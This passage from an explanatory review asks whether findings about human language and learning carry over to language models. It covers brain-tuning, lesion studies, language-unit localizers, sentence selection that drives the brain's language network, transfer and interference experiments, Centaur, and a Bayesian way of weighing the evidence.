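The size of the damage is also hard to judge, because a win rate shows how consistently one model beats another but not by how much. The classifiers test only whether information is available in the activations, not whether the model uses it. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the least demanding of the four things a brain and a model might share, an overlap between the information that predicts brain activity and the information that linguistic tasks require.

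### Training models on brain recordings

Merlin and Toneva also ran the procedure in the opposite direction, removing the reversal layer so that the model learned to predict the recordings better. They call this brain-tuning. Brain-tuned models did significantly better on the linguistic datasets than the control models in every combination of model and recordings. However, training with scrambled recordings may have harmed the controls, so the original models are a fairer comparison. The brain-tuned versions significantly beat the original models in four of the six combinations, and Merlin and Toneva acknowledge that the original models remained stronger in some settings.

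Toneva reports that brain-tuned speech models also predict brain activity for people and stories that were not part of the training, and that their layers match the brain's order of processing more closely than before tuning. Earlier studies that Merlin and Toneva cite found that brain-tuning improved speech models on tasks involving meaning.

These results suggest that brain recordings contain information about language that small models represent poorly. The largest text model in Merlin and Toneva's study had about 1 billion weights, and a much larger model might already have learned the same information from text. An improvement over the original model could also come partly from extra training on the stories themselves, so a useful control would be a model tuned to predict scrambled recordings without the reversal layer.

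Brain-tuning does little to justify applying findings about human learning to a model. It optimizes the model for a high brain score, so the score is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it would be for a model never trained on brain data. It also leaves the model's learning procedure unchanged, so tuning gives no reason to expect human-like transfer or forgetting.

### Lesions in multilingual models

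Merlin and Toneva reduced the match with the brain and measured linguistic ability. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, did the reverse by disabling weights that were important for language and measuring how well the model still predicted brain activity. They used six models with roughly 7 to 14 billion weights, from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. The fMRI recordings, which Yang and colleagues also used, came from 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French.

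To find the important weights, the team trained each model further on novels in each language, such as *Jane Eyre* for English and *Les Misérables* for French. They scored each weight θᵢ by its size and by how strongly the training tried to change it:

importance(θᵢ) = |θᵢ| · Σ |∂L/∂θᵢ|

where L is the error in predicting the next word and the sum runs over the training steps. Adding a weight's scores for the three languages gave its importance to a shared core. The team set the top 1% of core weights to zero, spreading the lesion across all layers so that no single layer took most of the damage. They made separate lesions for weights that were much more important to one language than to the other two.

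The core lesion reduced the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity by 60.32% on average, with the greatest losses in the temporal and frontal areas that process language. Cui and colleagues also compared this lesion with a lesion of randomly chosen weights, to separate the effect of deleting these particular weights from the effect of deleting weights in general.

The core lesion also destroyed the models' ability to predict text. A standard measure of this ability is perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprisal. The intact Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights had a perplexity of 6.75, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.75 equally likely tokens. After the core lesion, its perplexity was about 3.8 million. Giving the same probability to every token in a vocabulary of 150,000 would produce a perplexity of 150,000, so the lesioned model predicted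 text much worse than uniform guessing would.

It would be surprising if a model that can no longer predict text still predicted brain activity well. Cui and colleagues recognize this problem and propose two additional controls: varying the percentage of weights they remove, and comparing lesions of different weights that damage word prediction equally. The lesion of random weights doesn't provide this second comparison unless it damages the model just as badly. The lesioned model also keeps 40% of its correlation with brain activity even though it can no longer predict text, so some of the original correlation probably came from simpler properties, such as which words were spoken, or how many.

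The lesions specific to one language are more useful because they left most of the models' abilities intact. Predictions generally worsened most when the lesion matched the listeners' language. Lesions of English or French weights also affected predictions for both English and French listeners more than for Chinese listeners, as one might expect given the similarity between English and French. Cui and colleagues take these results as evidence for a shared core with specialized additions for each language.

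The models probably have this organization, but the evidence that the brain does is weaker. Each group heard the story only in its own language. Lesioning a model's English weights makes it worse at representing English text, and so worse at predicting the response of anyone who hears that text, however the listener's brain divides its work. Testing bilingual people, which the team recommends for other reasons, would help separate the effects of the listener's native language from those of the story's language. Even then, the lesions would show which weights the prediction depends on but, as Cui and colleagues say, would not imply that the cortex implements the same algorithm as a transformer.

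### Finding language units with a test from neuroscience

Researchers can also choose what to remove by using the test that locates the language network in people, which compares responses to sentences and to made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this test to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, all 12 words long, and recorded every number in the output of every layer. Each of these numbers is a unit, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units. They labelled the units that responded most selectively to sentences as the model's language units.

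In ten models, switching off the top 1% of these units badly damaged performance on tests of grammar and language understanding. Given the prompt "The quick brown fox", models with this lesion produced gibberish, while models with the same number of random units switched off still completed the familiar sentence. Switching off only 0.125% of the units had a large effect (Cohen's d = 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units). Cohen's d, like Hedges' g, measures a difference in standard deviations.

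The language units also resembled the human language network in responding most to sentences, and more to ordinary sentences than to arithmetic or computer code. They predicted brain recordings better than random units, but the advantage was significant only when the regression used a small subset of units. A regression can apparently recover much of the same information from enough random units.

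Comparing against random units controls for the number of units removed but not for how active they are. Units that respond strongly to sentences might have larger activations than average, and switching them off would then disturb the model more, whatever their function. A follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), adds a second baseline of units that are barely active during the task. Random units with the same typical activity as the language units would control for activity more directly.

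AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for counterparts to two other brain networks. The multiple demand network responds to mentally demanding problems, such as hard arithmetic, and the theory of mind network responds when people reason about what others believe. Switching off the units that the corresponding tests identified had the expected effect on mathematics in only three of ten models and on reasoning about false beliefs in only four. The models had at most 13 billion weights, so larger ones might be more specialized.

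Damage confined to the human language network often spares arithmetic and reasoning about other people's beliefs, but according to AlKhamissi and colleagues, a model without its language units can't do any task, because it can't understand the question. A test similar to the one used on people therefore found units that respond like the human network, but losing them has different effects.

### Whether damage to language reaches other skills

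If linguistic ability underlay everything a model does, damaging or improving it would also affect skills far removed from language. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using six larger models with 24 to 123 billion weights. Their 46 tasks covered four domains that different brain networks support in humans: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about other people.

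Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, "the key" should lead to "is", and "the keys" to "are". For each neuron, the researchers estimated

importance ≈ (a_other − a_original) · ∂d/∂a

where a is the neuron's activation on each version of the problem and d is how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the answer for the other version. The result approximates how much the model's preference would change if the neuron behaved as it does on the other problem. The team then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the other version, and tested the model on a different task.

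| Domain of the task that identified the neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Loss of accuracy in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Over all pairs of tasks, accuracy fell by 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which could explain some of this pattern. But GPT-2, which represents the meanings of words but can't solve the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else. Han and colleagues also found that the overlap between tasks carried information beyond the similarity of their wording.

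The finding that language neurons hardly affect reasoning seems to contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues. The results most likely differ because the two teams selected different kinds of units. A unit that responds more strongly to sentences than to made-up words may be necessary for reading any question. A neuron that distinguishes "key" from "keys" has a narrower grammatical role, so a model can lose such neurons and still understand an arithmetic problem.

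Han and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence so far that some models are divided into parts much as the brain is, and it doesn't depend on a brain score. It also limits what Merlin and Toneva's result can tell us about skills far from language. Merlin and Toneva's datasets all test properties of language, and even the tasks labelled "reasoning" concern things like negation and speculation in a sentence. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) defines formal linguistic competence as the computations that take place in the human language network, and damage to this competence need not affect a model's ability to plan or do mathematics.

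Separate neurons do not guarantee separate learning, however, because training on one task can also change weights that other tasks use.

### Choosing sentences that move the brain

Researchers can intervene on a healthy volunteer's brain by choosing what the volunteer reads, though they can't remove parts of it. Vision researchers had already used neural networks to generate images that changed activity in monkeys' visual areas. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, tried something similar with sentences.

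Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences during fMRI. The researchers averaged the responses across the language network and across people to get one number per sentence, then fitted a ridge regression to predict this number from the activations of a middle layer of GPT-2 XL. On held-out sentences, the predictions correlated with the responses at 0.38, with a noise ceiling of 0.56. The researchers then used the regression to predict the response to about 1.8 million sentences from nine collections of text. They selected the 250 with the highest predictions, called drive sentences (such as "Turin loves me not, nor will"), and the 250 with the lowest, called suppress sentences (such as "We were sitting on the couch").

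Three new volunteers then read the selected sentences mixed at random with the original 1,000, and four others read most of them grouped into blocks by type.

| Response compared with ordinary sentences | Sentences mixed at random (3 people) | Sentences in blocks (4 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Drive sentences | 85.7% higher | 12.9% higher |
| Suppress sentences | 97.5% lower | 56.6% lower |

The effect went in the predicted direction in both designs, but its size varied widely. The percentages are relative to the response to ordinary sentences, so they look large when that response is small. On a standardized scale, the response in the mixed design was 0.27 higher for drive sentences than for ordinary sentences, and 0.29 lower for suppress sentences.

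This experiment avoids several of the problems with earlier brain scores. It tested new sentences on new people, so similar recordings made moments apart could not improve the regression's predictions. The sentences had no position in a passage, and the original 1,000 all had the same number of words. For those 1,000, predictions correlated with the new volunteers' responses at 0.30. The correlation over all 1,500 was 0.43, partly because the other 500 were chosen to produce extreme responses.

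The selected sentences also fell outside the distribution on which the researchers had fitted the regression. Their predicted responses extended far beyond the range for the original sentences, and the actual responses still followed the predictions. This is a harder test than predicting responses to more sentences of the same sort. The selected sentences, which people had written, worked in both directions, raising and lowering the response. In a further experiment with two people, the team instead altered random sentences step by step to raise or lower the predicted response. The altered sentences raised the actual response by 57% but failed to lower it. Tuckute and colleagues suggest that this was because many of them resembled lists of words, which were absent from the data used to fit the regression.

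The team had people rate sentences on ten properties to find out what the network responds to. Surprisal and well-formedness were especially important. Many of the drive sentences are odd or slightly ungrammatical, while the suppress sentences are ordinary and easy to read. A much simpler model that ranked sentences by surprisal might therefore also find some that raise or lower the response, so GPT-2 XL's success doesn't show that the brain uses the model's other features.

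Control over a system doesn't require a shared mechanism either. A rider can learn which sounds startle a horse without being startled by them. Tuckute and colleagues' experiment establishes that GPT-2 XL's activations contain information that determines how strongly the language network responds, and that this relationship holds across people. The response was a single number per sentence, averaged over the whole network, so two sentences with different meanings could have the same predicted value. The experiment therefore makes it more reasonable to use a model to predict which sentences people's language areas will respond to most strongly, but it is not evidence about what a reader or the model would learn from them.

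## Looking for the human finding in the network itself

Researchers can also test a finding about people directly on a network, without using brain data. They give people and networks the same lessons and check whether the results follow the same pattern. They still have to choose a network, a task that both can do, and a measure that means the same thing for both. But unlike a brain score, this comparison can show how practice changes each learner.

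### Plants on a ring

*Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and networks learn two tasks in a row. People learned where six fictional plants grow on a ring in summer and in winter. They turned a dial to show where a plant grows in summer, saw the right answer, and then did the same for winter. In the first task, A, every plant's winter location was the same angle away from its summer location, such as 120° clockwise. The experimenters never showed the winter location of one plant, so only people who had learned this rule could work it out from the summer location.

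After 120 trials, task B began with six new plants, but nobody told the participants that the task had changed. In the Same group, the rule stayed at 120°. In the Near group it shifted by 30°, for example to 150°, and in the Far group by 180°, to 300°. After 120 trials of task B, everyone returned to the first six plants, with feedback only on summer locations, so their winter answers showed which rule they were now using. "Far" means an opposite rule in the same game, so the experiment did not test transfer between unrelated skills, such as chess and legal drafting.

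The 305 participants, about 100 per group, took part online in two samples, the second a replication of the first. Holton and colleagues registered their main predictions in advance. They also trained a twin network for each person on the same plants, in the same order and with the same feedback. Each twin was a linear network with one hidden layer, like those that Saxe and colleagues analyzed, and computed y = W²W¹x, where x is a list with a 1 for the plant on screen and zeros for the others, and y gives the coordinates of the summer and winter locations. W¹ has a separate column for each plant, while all the plants share W², so the network can carry over what it learns from one plant to another only through W². Once W² contains the 120° rule, the network can learn a new plant with that rule by changing only the plant's column. If training on task B then changes W², the network will apply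 the new rule to the old plants even though their columns haven't changed.

The team scored each answer as 1 minus the error divided by 180°, so a perfect answer scores 1 and an answer on the opposite side of the ring scores 0. They measured transfer as the change in winter accuracy between the last round of task A and the first round of task B, and interference as the probability that a learner used rule B when tested again on task A. The ranges for people are 95% confidence intervals, and d is Cohen's d.

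| Difference between groups | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, Same minus Far | 0.19 to 0.29 (d = 1.33) | 0.94 |
| Transfer, Near minus Far | 0.13 to 0.23 (d = 0.93) | about 0.80 |
| Interference, Near minus Far | 0.08 to 0.31 (d = 0.53) | about 1 |

In both people and networks, similar rules made the second task easier but did more damage to performance on the first. The interference effect appeared in both samples (d = 0.55 and 0.50). The interference analysis left out 28 people who kept using rule A throughout task B, since they had learned nothing that could interfere.

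The sizes of the effects are very different, though. Networks switched completely to rule B in the Near condition and didn't switch at all in the Far condition. Transfer also differed more between conditions in networks than in people. In the Far condition, the networks at first came close to applying the old rule, which gives an answer on the wrong side of the ring and a score of 0. People in the Far group made errors all over the ring, and random answers would score 0.5 on average. Holton and colleagues conclude that these people learned the new task from scratch.

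### Shared and separate subspaces

The networks are simple enough that we can see why similar tasks interfere. After task A, the hidden layer represented the plants in a plane, a two-dimensional subspace of its activity. When the new rule was the same or close, the network put the new plants in the same plane. It learned task B quickly because W² was already nearly right, but adjusting W² for the new plants also changed its answers for the old ones. When the new rule was opposite, the network put the new plants in a second plane at 90° to the first, doubling the number of dimensions. Learning started slowly, but the network retained the old rule.

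The geometry of the task explains why a 180° shift has this effect. Write the correct output for a plant as its summer coordinates followed by its winter coordinates. If δ is the shift between the two rules and φ is the angle between the summer locations of an old plant and a new one, the angle between their outputs has the cosine

½[cos φ + cos(φ + δ)] = cos(φ + δ/2) · cos(δ/2)

The largest possible value is cos(δ/2), so the planes of correct outputs for the two tasks are δ/2 apart. That is 0° in the Same condition, 15° in the Near condition and 90° in the Far condition. The networks' hidden planes were 0°, 0° and 90° apart, so the 15° difference in the Near condition did not appear in them. People might not have responded like this, because the Far rule is easy to put into words as "the opposite side from before", and a person could have found it a simple variation on the old rule.

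### Lumpers and splitters

People in the Near group fell into two clusters. Of the 80 people in the analysis, 38 used rule B when they returned to the old plants, and 42 went back to rule A. Holton and colleagues call the first cluster "lumpers" and the second "splitters", after Charles Darwin's terms for naturalists who preferred to merge or divide species.

They reproduced the two groups by changing the size of a network's starting weights. A network with small starting weights learns in the rich regime, in which the hidden layer reorganizes around the structure of the task. A network with large ones learns in the lazy regime, in which the hidden layer mostly keeps its random starting responses. These responses differ for every plant, which makes plants easy to tell apart but rules hard to extend.

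| Near condition | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy at the start of task B | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy on the plant with no winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on summer locations in task A | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Probability of using rule B when retested on task A | high, by definition | low, by definition | 1.00 | 0.20 |

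The team sorted people only by interference, so the other measures could have come out differently. Lumpers remembered summer locations, which no rule could help them recall, less well than splitters did, so they weren't simply trying harder. They were also worse at recalling whether a plant had first appeared in the first or second half of the experiment (75.5% correct, against 90.2% for splitters). The planes for the two tasks were less than 1° apart in the rich networks and 75° apart in the lazy ones. Holton and colleagues tried three other ways of protecting a network's earlier learning, including replaying old examples, but none reproduced the splitters' combination of good memory and poor generalization.

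This is strong evidence that a human pattern of transfer and interference can appear in a network, but these networks are much simpler than language models, with one hidden layer and no nonlinear step. The main effects also appeared in networks with a simple nonlinearity, but the team leaves open whether the principles hold in the deeper networks of modern AI. Matching the whole Near group required a mixture of rich and lazy networks. The size of the starting weights has no direct counterpart in biology. The study included no brain recordings, so separate subspaces in the human brain remain a prediction.

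### Task similarity and brain activity

Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, did record brain activity, using MEG, while 54 people learned two tasks that involved predicting whether a seed would grow or die. For one kind of seed, the answer depended on the amounts of sun and water, and for the other, on the seed's position on a map. For half the participants, the two tasks had the same structure, so the pattern linking sun and water to growth also linked the map's two coordinates to growth. For the other half, the map pattern was flipped. Participants saw trials from the two tasks mixed together throughout.

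People who had the shared structure did worse during training than people without it (60% correct against 67%, d = 0.80), though the team had expected it to help. The gap shrank in a later test and was no longer significant, and both groups classified new examples about equally well.

The recordings suggest a reason. Menghi and colleagues used RSA to check whether the brain responded similarly to matching points in the two tasks, such as plenty of sun in one and a particular side of the map in the other. During training, it did in the group with the shared structure. By the test, matching points produced dissimilar responses in both groups. People may therefore have confused the two similar tasks at first and gradually separated them.

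The team also trained networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the tasks. When the features of the two tasks entered the network through separate inputs, both structures were equally easy to learn. When both tasks used the same inputs, the shared structure was much easier. The shared structure was harder, as it was for people, only when the inputs partly overlapped. The researchers introduced the overlap to produce interference, so the match in behavior alone is weak evidence. However, the overlap implies that the brain should represent the two tasks similarly at first, and the recordings from the group with the shared structure are consistent with this.

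In Holton and colleagues' experiment, a similar task was easier to learn, while here it was harder. Menghi and colleagues suggest that the training schedule explains the difference, because Holton and colleagues taught one task after the other. That is plausible, but neither team tried both schedules, and the tasks differ in other ways. If the schedule is responsible, we can't apply the finding that similar tasks help each other to a network without also specifying the training schedule.

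### The order of lessons

In some tasks, people and standard networks learn better from opposite training schedules. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, reanalyzed an experiment in which people learned which trees to plant in two gardens. In one garden only the density of leaves mattered, and in the other only the density of branches. People did better after long blocks of one garden at a time than after trials that switched between gardens at random. A standard network with one hidden layer learned both tasks perfectly when the trials were mixed, but forgot the first task when it trained in blocks.

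Flesch and colleagues had to add two mechanisms to their network to match people. One carried part of each trial's signals over into the next, which blurs the two tasks when they alternate. The other strengthened the connections between the signal for the current task and the hidden units with relevant information. A modified network can therefore show a human finding that the ordinary version does not.

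Language models complicate matters because they can learn in two ways. In-weights learning changes the model's weights through training. In in-context learning, the model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, and the pattern exists only in its activations, with no change to the weights. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) proposes that these two kinds of learning explain why people sometimes learn better when examples are grouped in blocks and sometimes when they are mixed.

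They started from a study in which people sorted items into two categories. People learned better from examples grouped in blocks when a simple rule on one feature separated the categories (d = 0.47), and from mixed examples when the boundary depended on both features at once (d = 0.33). A new network that could learn only by changing its weights did better with mixed examples in both cases, because training on each block overwrote what it had learned from the one before.

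Russin and colleagues then trained a network on many small categorization tasks until it could solve new ones from examples in context. With its weights frozen, it learned simple rules better from blocks and did poorly on the two-feature boundary. When its weights could also change, the network reproduced the full human pattern. On simple rules, in-context learning succeeded, so the network made few errors and its weights changed little. On the two-feature boundary, it made many errors, which changed the weights more and restored the advantage of mixing.

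The network's preference for blocks is weaker evidence than the team's tests of two language models, because the team had given the network practice tasks with simple rules and blocked examples. In the tests, people and language models had to learn the coordinates of colored animals on a grid, where color set one coordinate and species the other. People studied 9 of the 25 combinations and had to work out the rest. After blocked study 47 of 58 people succeeded, compared with 36 of 60 after mixed study. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also worked out the unseen combinations and did better with blocks, although nobody had trained them on tasks like this. Both did poorly on a rotated grid, where no simple rule links color or species to a coordinate.

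Russin and colleagues tested the language models only on examples in a prompt. Further training changes a model's weights, and in their smaller networks, learning through weight changes worked better when lessons were mixed. The human finding about the order of lessons could therefore hold for a model's prompts and fail for its training. People's memory shows a similar division. They learn more slowly when they have to hold a lot in mind, but retain more afterwards. When the team interfered with a network's access to its context, the network also learned more slowly and made more errors, but remembered more once the context was gone.

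Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, studied what makes a learner adopt one kind of learning rather than the other. They trained 530 people and many small transformers to match images with labels. A learner could memorize each pair or discover that the right label was always three steps clockwise from the matching image in a ring on the screen. The experimenters varied how often each image appeared, then tested people with new images, which they could label only by using the rule, and with old images in a new ring, which they could label only from memory.

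| Training images | People: new images | People: old images from memory | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally common | 85.7% | 7.3% | Learned the rule, not the pairs |
| A few extremely common | 17.0% | 97.4% | Learned the pairs, not the rule |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. People and transformers switched from using the rule to relying on memory at about the same degree of repetition. When half the trials were varied and half were repetitive, 34% of people and about 62% of transformers learned both the rule and the pairs. Ordinary feed-forward networks and recurrent networks learned the pairs but didn't learn the rule in context.

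People and transformers differed, however, in how the order of training affected them. People who saw the varied trials first learned the rule better than people who saw the repetitive ones first, and remembered the pairs just as well. Transformers forgot what they had learned in the first half of training, whichever trials came first. So although the mix of examples affected these people and networks similarly, a match on one learning effect is a poor guide to the next. These transformers had two layers and no previous training. Larger ones behaved similarly in the team's checks, but the researchers caution that scale and pretraining could change the results.

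### Believable conclusions

Findings about human reasoning are easier to test on full-sized language models, because the models can answer the same written questions as people. One well-established finding is that people judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. For example, the argument "All whales live in water; some things that live in water are mammals; so some whales are mammals" has a true conclusion that does not follow from the premises. Replacing "mammals" with "fish" keeps the logic the same but makes the conclusion false, so the error is much easier to see.

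Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new problems that the models couldn't have seen in training. They gave these to people and to models including Chinchilla, several versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5. On arguments like the one about whales, both people and models tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed. Problems that were harder for people were also harder for the models, even after the team accounted for the type of problem. On simple comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models were usually right, and the content made no significant difference to their accuracy.

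The models were less like people on the Wason selection task. In the standard version, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are D, F, 3 and 7. To test the rule "if there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other", you need to turn over D and 7. Most people choose D and 3. People do better when the same logic concerns a familiar rule, such as a minimum drinking age. In Lampinen and colleagues' version, people overall did no better than chance, and only the 15% who answered most slowly beat chance on realistic rules. The models also did better with realistic rules, though for two models the advantage was only marginally significant. Larger models generally outperformed people and made different mistakes. People tended to choose the cards the rule mentioned, while models more often chose a card the "if" part didn't apply to.

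Asking the strongest models to reason step by step reduced the effect of content in some cases. Many current models reason at length before answering, so results from 2024 may overstate how much believability affects these models.

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the similarity. Models may copy human errors from their training text, or both people and models may benefit from a bias toward believable conclusions, since most of what they encounter is believable. If the first explanation is right, models should show the human errors that people often make in writing. If the second is right, they should show the human errors that are side effects of a useful bias. Neither explanation requires the model to process language as the brain does.

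### Centaur

Researchers can train human findings into a language model instead of waiting for them to appear. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* with Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions and what each participant saw and chose. The collection, called Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The team froze the original weights and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the total, to predict the choices.

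They then tested Centaur on participants whose data it had not seen. They measured the negative log-likelihood, the average surprisal of the choices people made, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Model | Average negative log-likelihood | Equivalent probability per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialized cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

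In all but one experiment, Centaur did better than the models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. It also did better than Llama on experiments outside its training data. One of these gave a familiar decision task a new story about magic carpets. Another offered three options where similar training experiments had offered two, and a third tested logical reasoning, which the team had deliberately left out of training.

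Predicting one choice at a time is a fairly forgiving test, because the model is given the person's real choices up to that point. Binz and colleagues therefore also ran Centaur by itself in three of the experiments, with its own earlier choices as the history. In a task about choosing between two slot machines, it earned about as much as people did. Like people, it also sometimes explored by choosing the machine it had less information about. Many ordinary language models don't do this, even though such models can predict brain activity.

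Although Binz and colleagues hadn't trained Centaur on brain data, its activations also predicted fMRI recordings slightly better than Llama's. In recordings of 94 people making decisions, Centaur did better at every layer the team tested. In recordings of five people reading the 1,000 six-word sentences that Tuckute and colleagues had used, Centaur's correlation was only about 0.007 higher (p = 0.045), and the difference wasn't significant at any single layer.

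Critics question what the behavioral scores show. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behavior without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. A model that has learned how human memory works should also have learned its limits, but a news article in Science (2025) reports that skeptics pointed out that Centaur can recall far more digits and respond faster than people can.

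The record of a person's choices could also make prediction easy for the wrong reason. Suppose someone repeats their previous choice 80% of the time. A model that knows only this habit has an average negative log-likelihood of

−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50

A coin flip would score 0.69, so the model has made much of the improvement needed for a good score without knowing what the experiment was about. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) separates the instructions, stimuli, feedback and choice history so that researchers can find out which of them a model uses. It notes that a model might succeed without following the task, either by using only the past choices or by using the layout of the text to find the choices and ignoring what the rest means.

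Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, changed Centaur's input to test whether it understood the tasks or relied on surface cues, and found a fundamental limitation in its understanding of instructions. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on a card-sorting task that wasn't in its training data, in which people have to discover the sorting rule and notice when it changes. A specialized model predicted human choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur did the task itself, it was less accurate than people. It kept using old rules after they had changed, and it abandoned correct ones much more often than people did.

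The criticisms don't refute Centaur's results on new experiments, because a habit of repeating choices wouldn't explain why it predicted choices in three-option tasks so much better than a specialized model. But they show that a model can fit one set of experiments well without behaving like people in another. Researchers had to train Llama on human choices to get this close to human behavior, so Centaur's human-like habits aren't evidence that an ordinary language model without that training has them.

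### Whether brain similarity predicted the matches

| Human finding | Networks that reproduced it | Where the match failed |
|---|---|---|
| A similar second task is easier but damages the first | Networks with one hidden layer | Rich networks forgot the first rule completely, while about half of people didn't |
| Similar tasks are harder to learn when mixed | Networks with one hidden layer and partly overlapping inputs | Separate or identical inputs |
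| Blocked study helps people learn simple rules | Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, from examples in a prompt | Networks that learned by changing their weights did better with mixing |
| Varied examples teach rules and repeated ones teach pairs | Transformers with two layers | Feed-forward and recurrent networks; also the benefit of seeing varied examples first |
| Believable conclusions seem valid | Several large language models | Errors on the Wason selection task |
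| People try uncertain options to learn about them | Centaur, after training on human choices | Many ordinary language models |

None of these researchers used a brain score to predict which human findings a network would reproduce. Holton and colleagues relied on the mathematics of learning in simple networks, and Russin and colleagues relied on how errors drive changes in weights. Lampinen and colleagues expected an effect of content because language models learn from human text. Menghi and colleagues used brain recordings to test how people represented the tasks, but never measured how well the network's activations predicted those recordings.

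Some of these predictions would also have been hard to make from a brain score. Russin and colleagues' network started each lesson with the same weights, so its score on any given set of recordings would have been the same each time, yet whether it learned better from blocked or mixed examples depended on the task. Brain scores that barely distinguish convolutional networks from transformers might also fail to distinguish a transformer that learns a rule in context from a recurrent network that doesn't.

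Networks with higher brain scores may still reproduce more human findings on average. To find out, researchers could give many models the same set of psychology experiments and check whether brain scores predict human-like results better than simpler measures, such as model size or accuracy at predicting words. Binz and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Centaur comes closest to this test, but it involves only two versions of one model. It also works in the opposite order, because they first trained Centaur to behave like people and then measured its match with the brain.

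## Deciding how far a human finding carries to language models

Nobody has yet tested, across many models, whether those with higher brain scores also produce more human-like results in psychology experiments. Anyone who wants to apply a human finding to a language model therefore has to combine several pieces of evidence of uneven quality. Probability theory, which has already helped to weigh brain scores as evidence about architecture, lets us do this while stating our assumptions. The probabilities in the calculations below are invented and serve only to show which quantities matter.

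### A brain score and a sharper test

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a language model and the brain share the mechanism behind some human finding. Otherwise they share only input statistics, the regularities in the language that both have encountered. The researcher expects a high brain score in 90% of cases with a shared mechanism and in 70% of cases without one. If the model does get a high score, the chance of a shared mechanism becomes

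(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76 = 0.36

The researcher then runs a test for which the two explanations predict different results, such as the questions about whales, cows and sharks. A model passes 80% of the time if it has the shared mechanism and 20% if it doesn't. Passing raises the chance that the model has the mechanism to 0.69, and failing lowers it to 0.12.

The arithmetic is simpler with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

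odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence with a shared mechanism / chance of the evidence without one)

The starting odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The table gives the effect of each kind of evidence on its own, always starting from 0.30.

| Evidence | Chance with a shared mechanism | Chance without one | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High brain score on a shuffled split | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.30 |
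| High brain score after the usual controls | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 0.36 |
| Passing the sharper test | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.63 |
| Passing a test that most models of either kind fail | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.81 |

How much a test result changes the probability that a model has the mechanism depends only on the ratio of the pass rates for models with and without it. A model could reach 95% of the noise ceiling, and the probability would still be 0.36 if 90% of models with the mechanism and 70% of models without it scored that high. Running only the sharper test gives 0.63, not far below the 0.69 from combining it with the brain score. The last row shows that a test can be informative even if most models with the mechanism fail it, as long as models without the mechanism almost never pass.

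The chances in the second column are harder to estimate. The 0.7 reflects the near-ties between architectures that Han, Poggio and Cheung found.

For the more modest claim that the brain and the model share information, it would be more reasonable to put the chance of seeing the same score at 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The score would then raise the probability of the claim from 0.30 to 0.79.

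### What the calculation hides

Multiplying the ratios for the brain score and the sharper test is valid only if the two results are independent once we know whether the model shares the mechanism. They probably aren't. Among models that lack the mechanism, those that learned more from their training text are likely to have higher brain scores and pass more tests. If 40% of the high-scoring models without the mechanism pass the sharper test, instead of 20%, the ratio for that test falls from 4 to 2. Passing then raises the chance that the model shares the mechanism to 0.52 instead of 0.69.

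If word position explains a high score on one dataset, it may well explain high scores on others, and ten such scores would then provide little more evidence than one. Treating the ten scores as independent makes the error worse, because it multiplies the odds by 1.29 ten times and raises the chance from 0.30 to 0.84.

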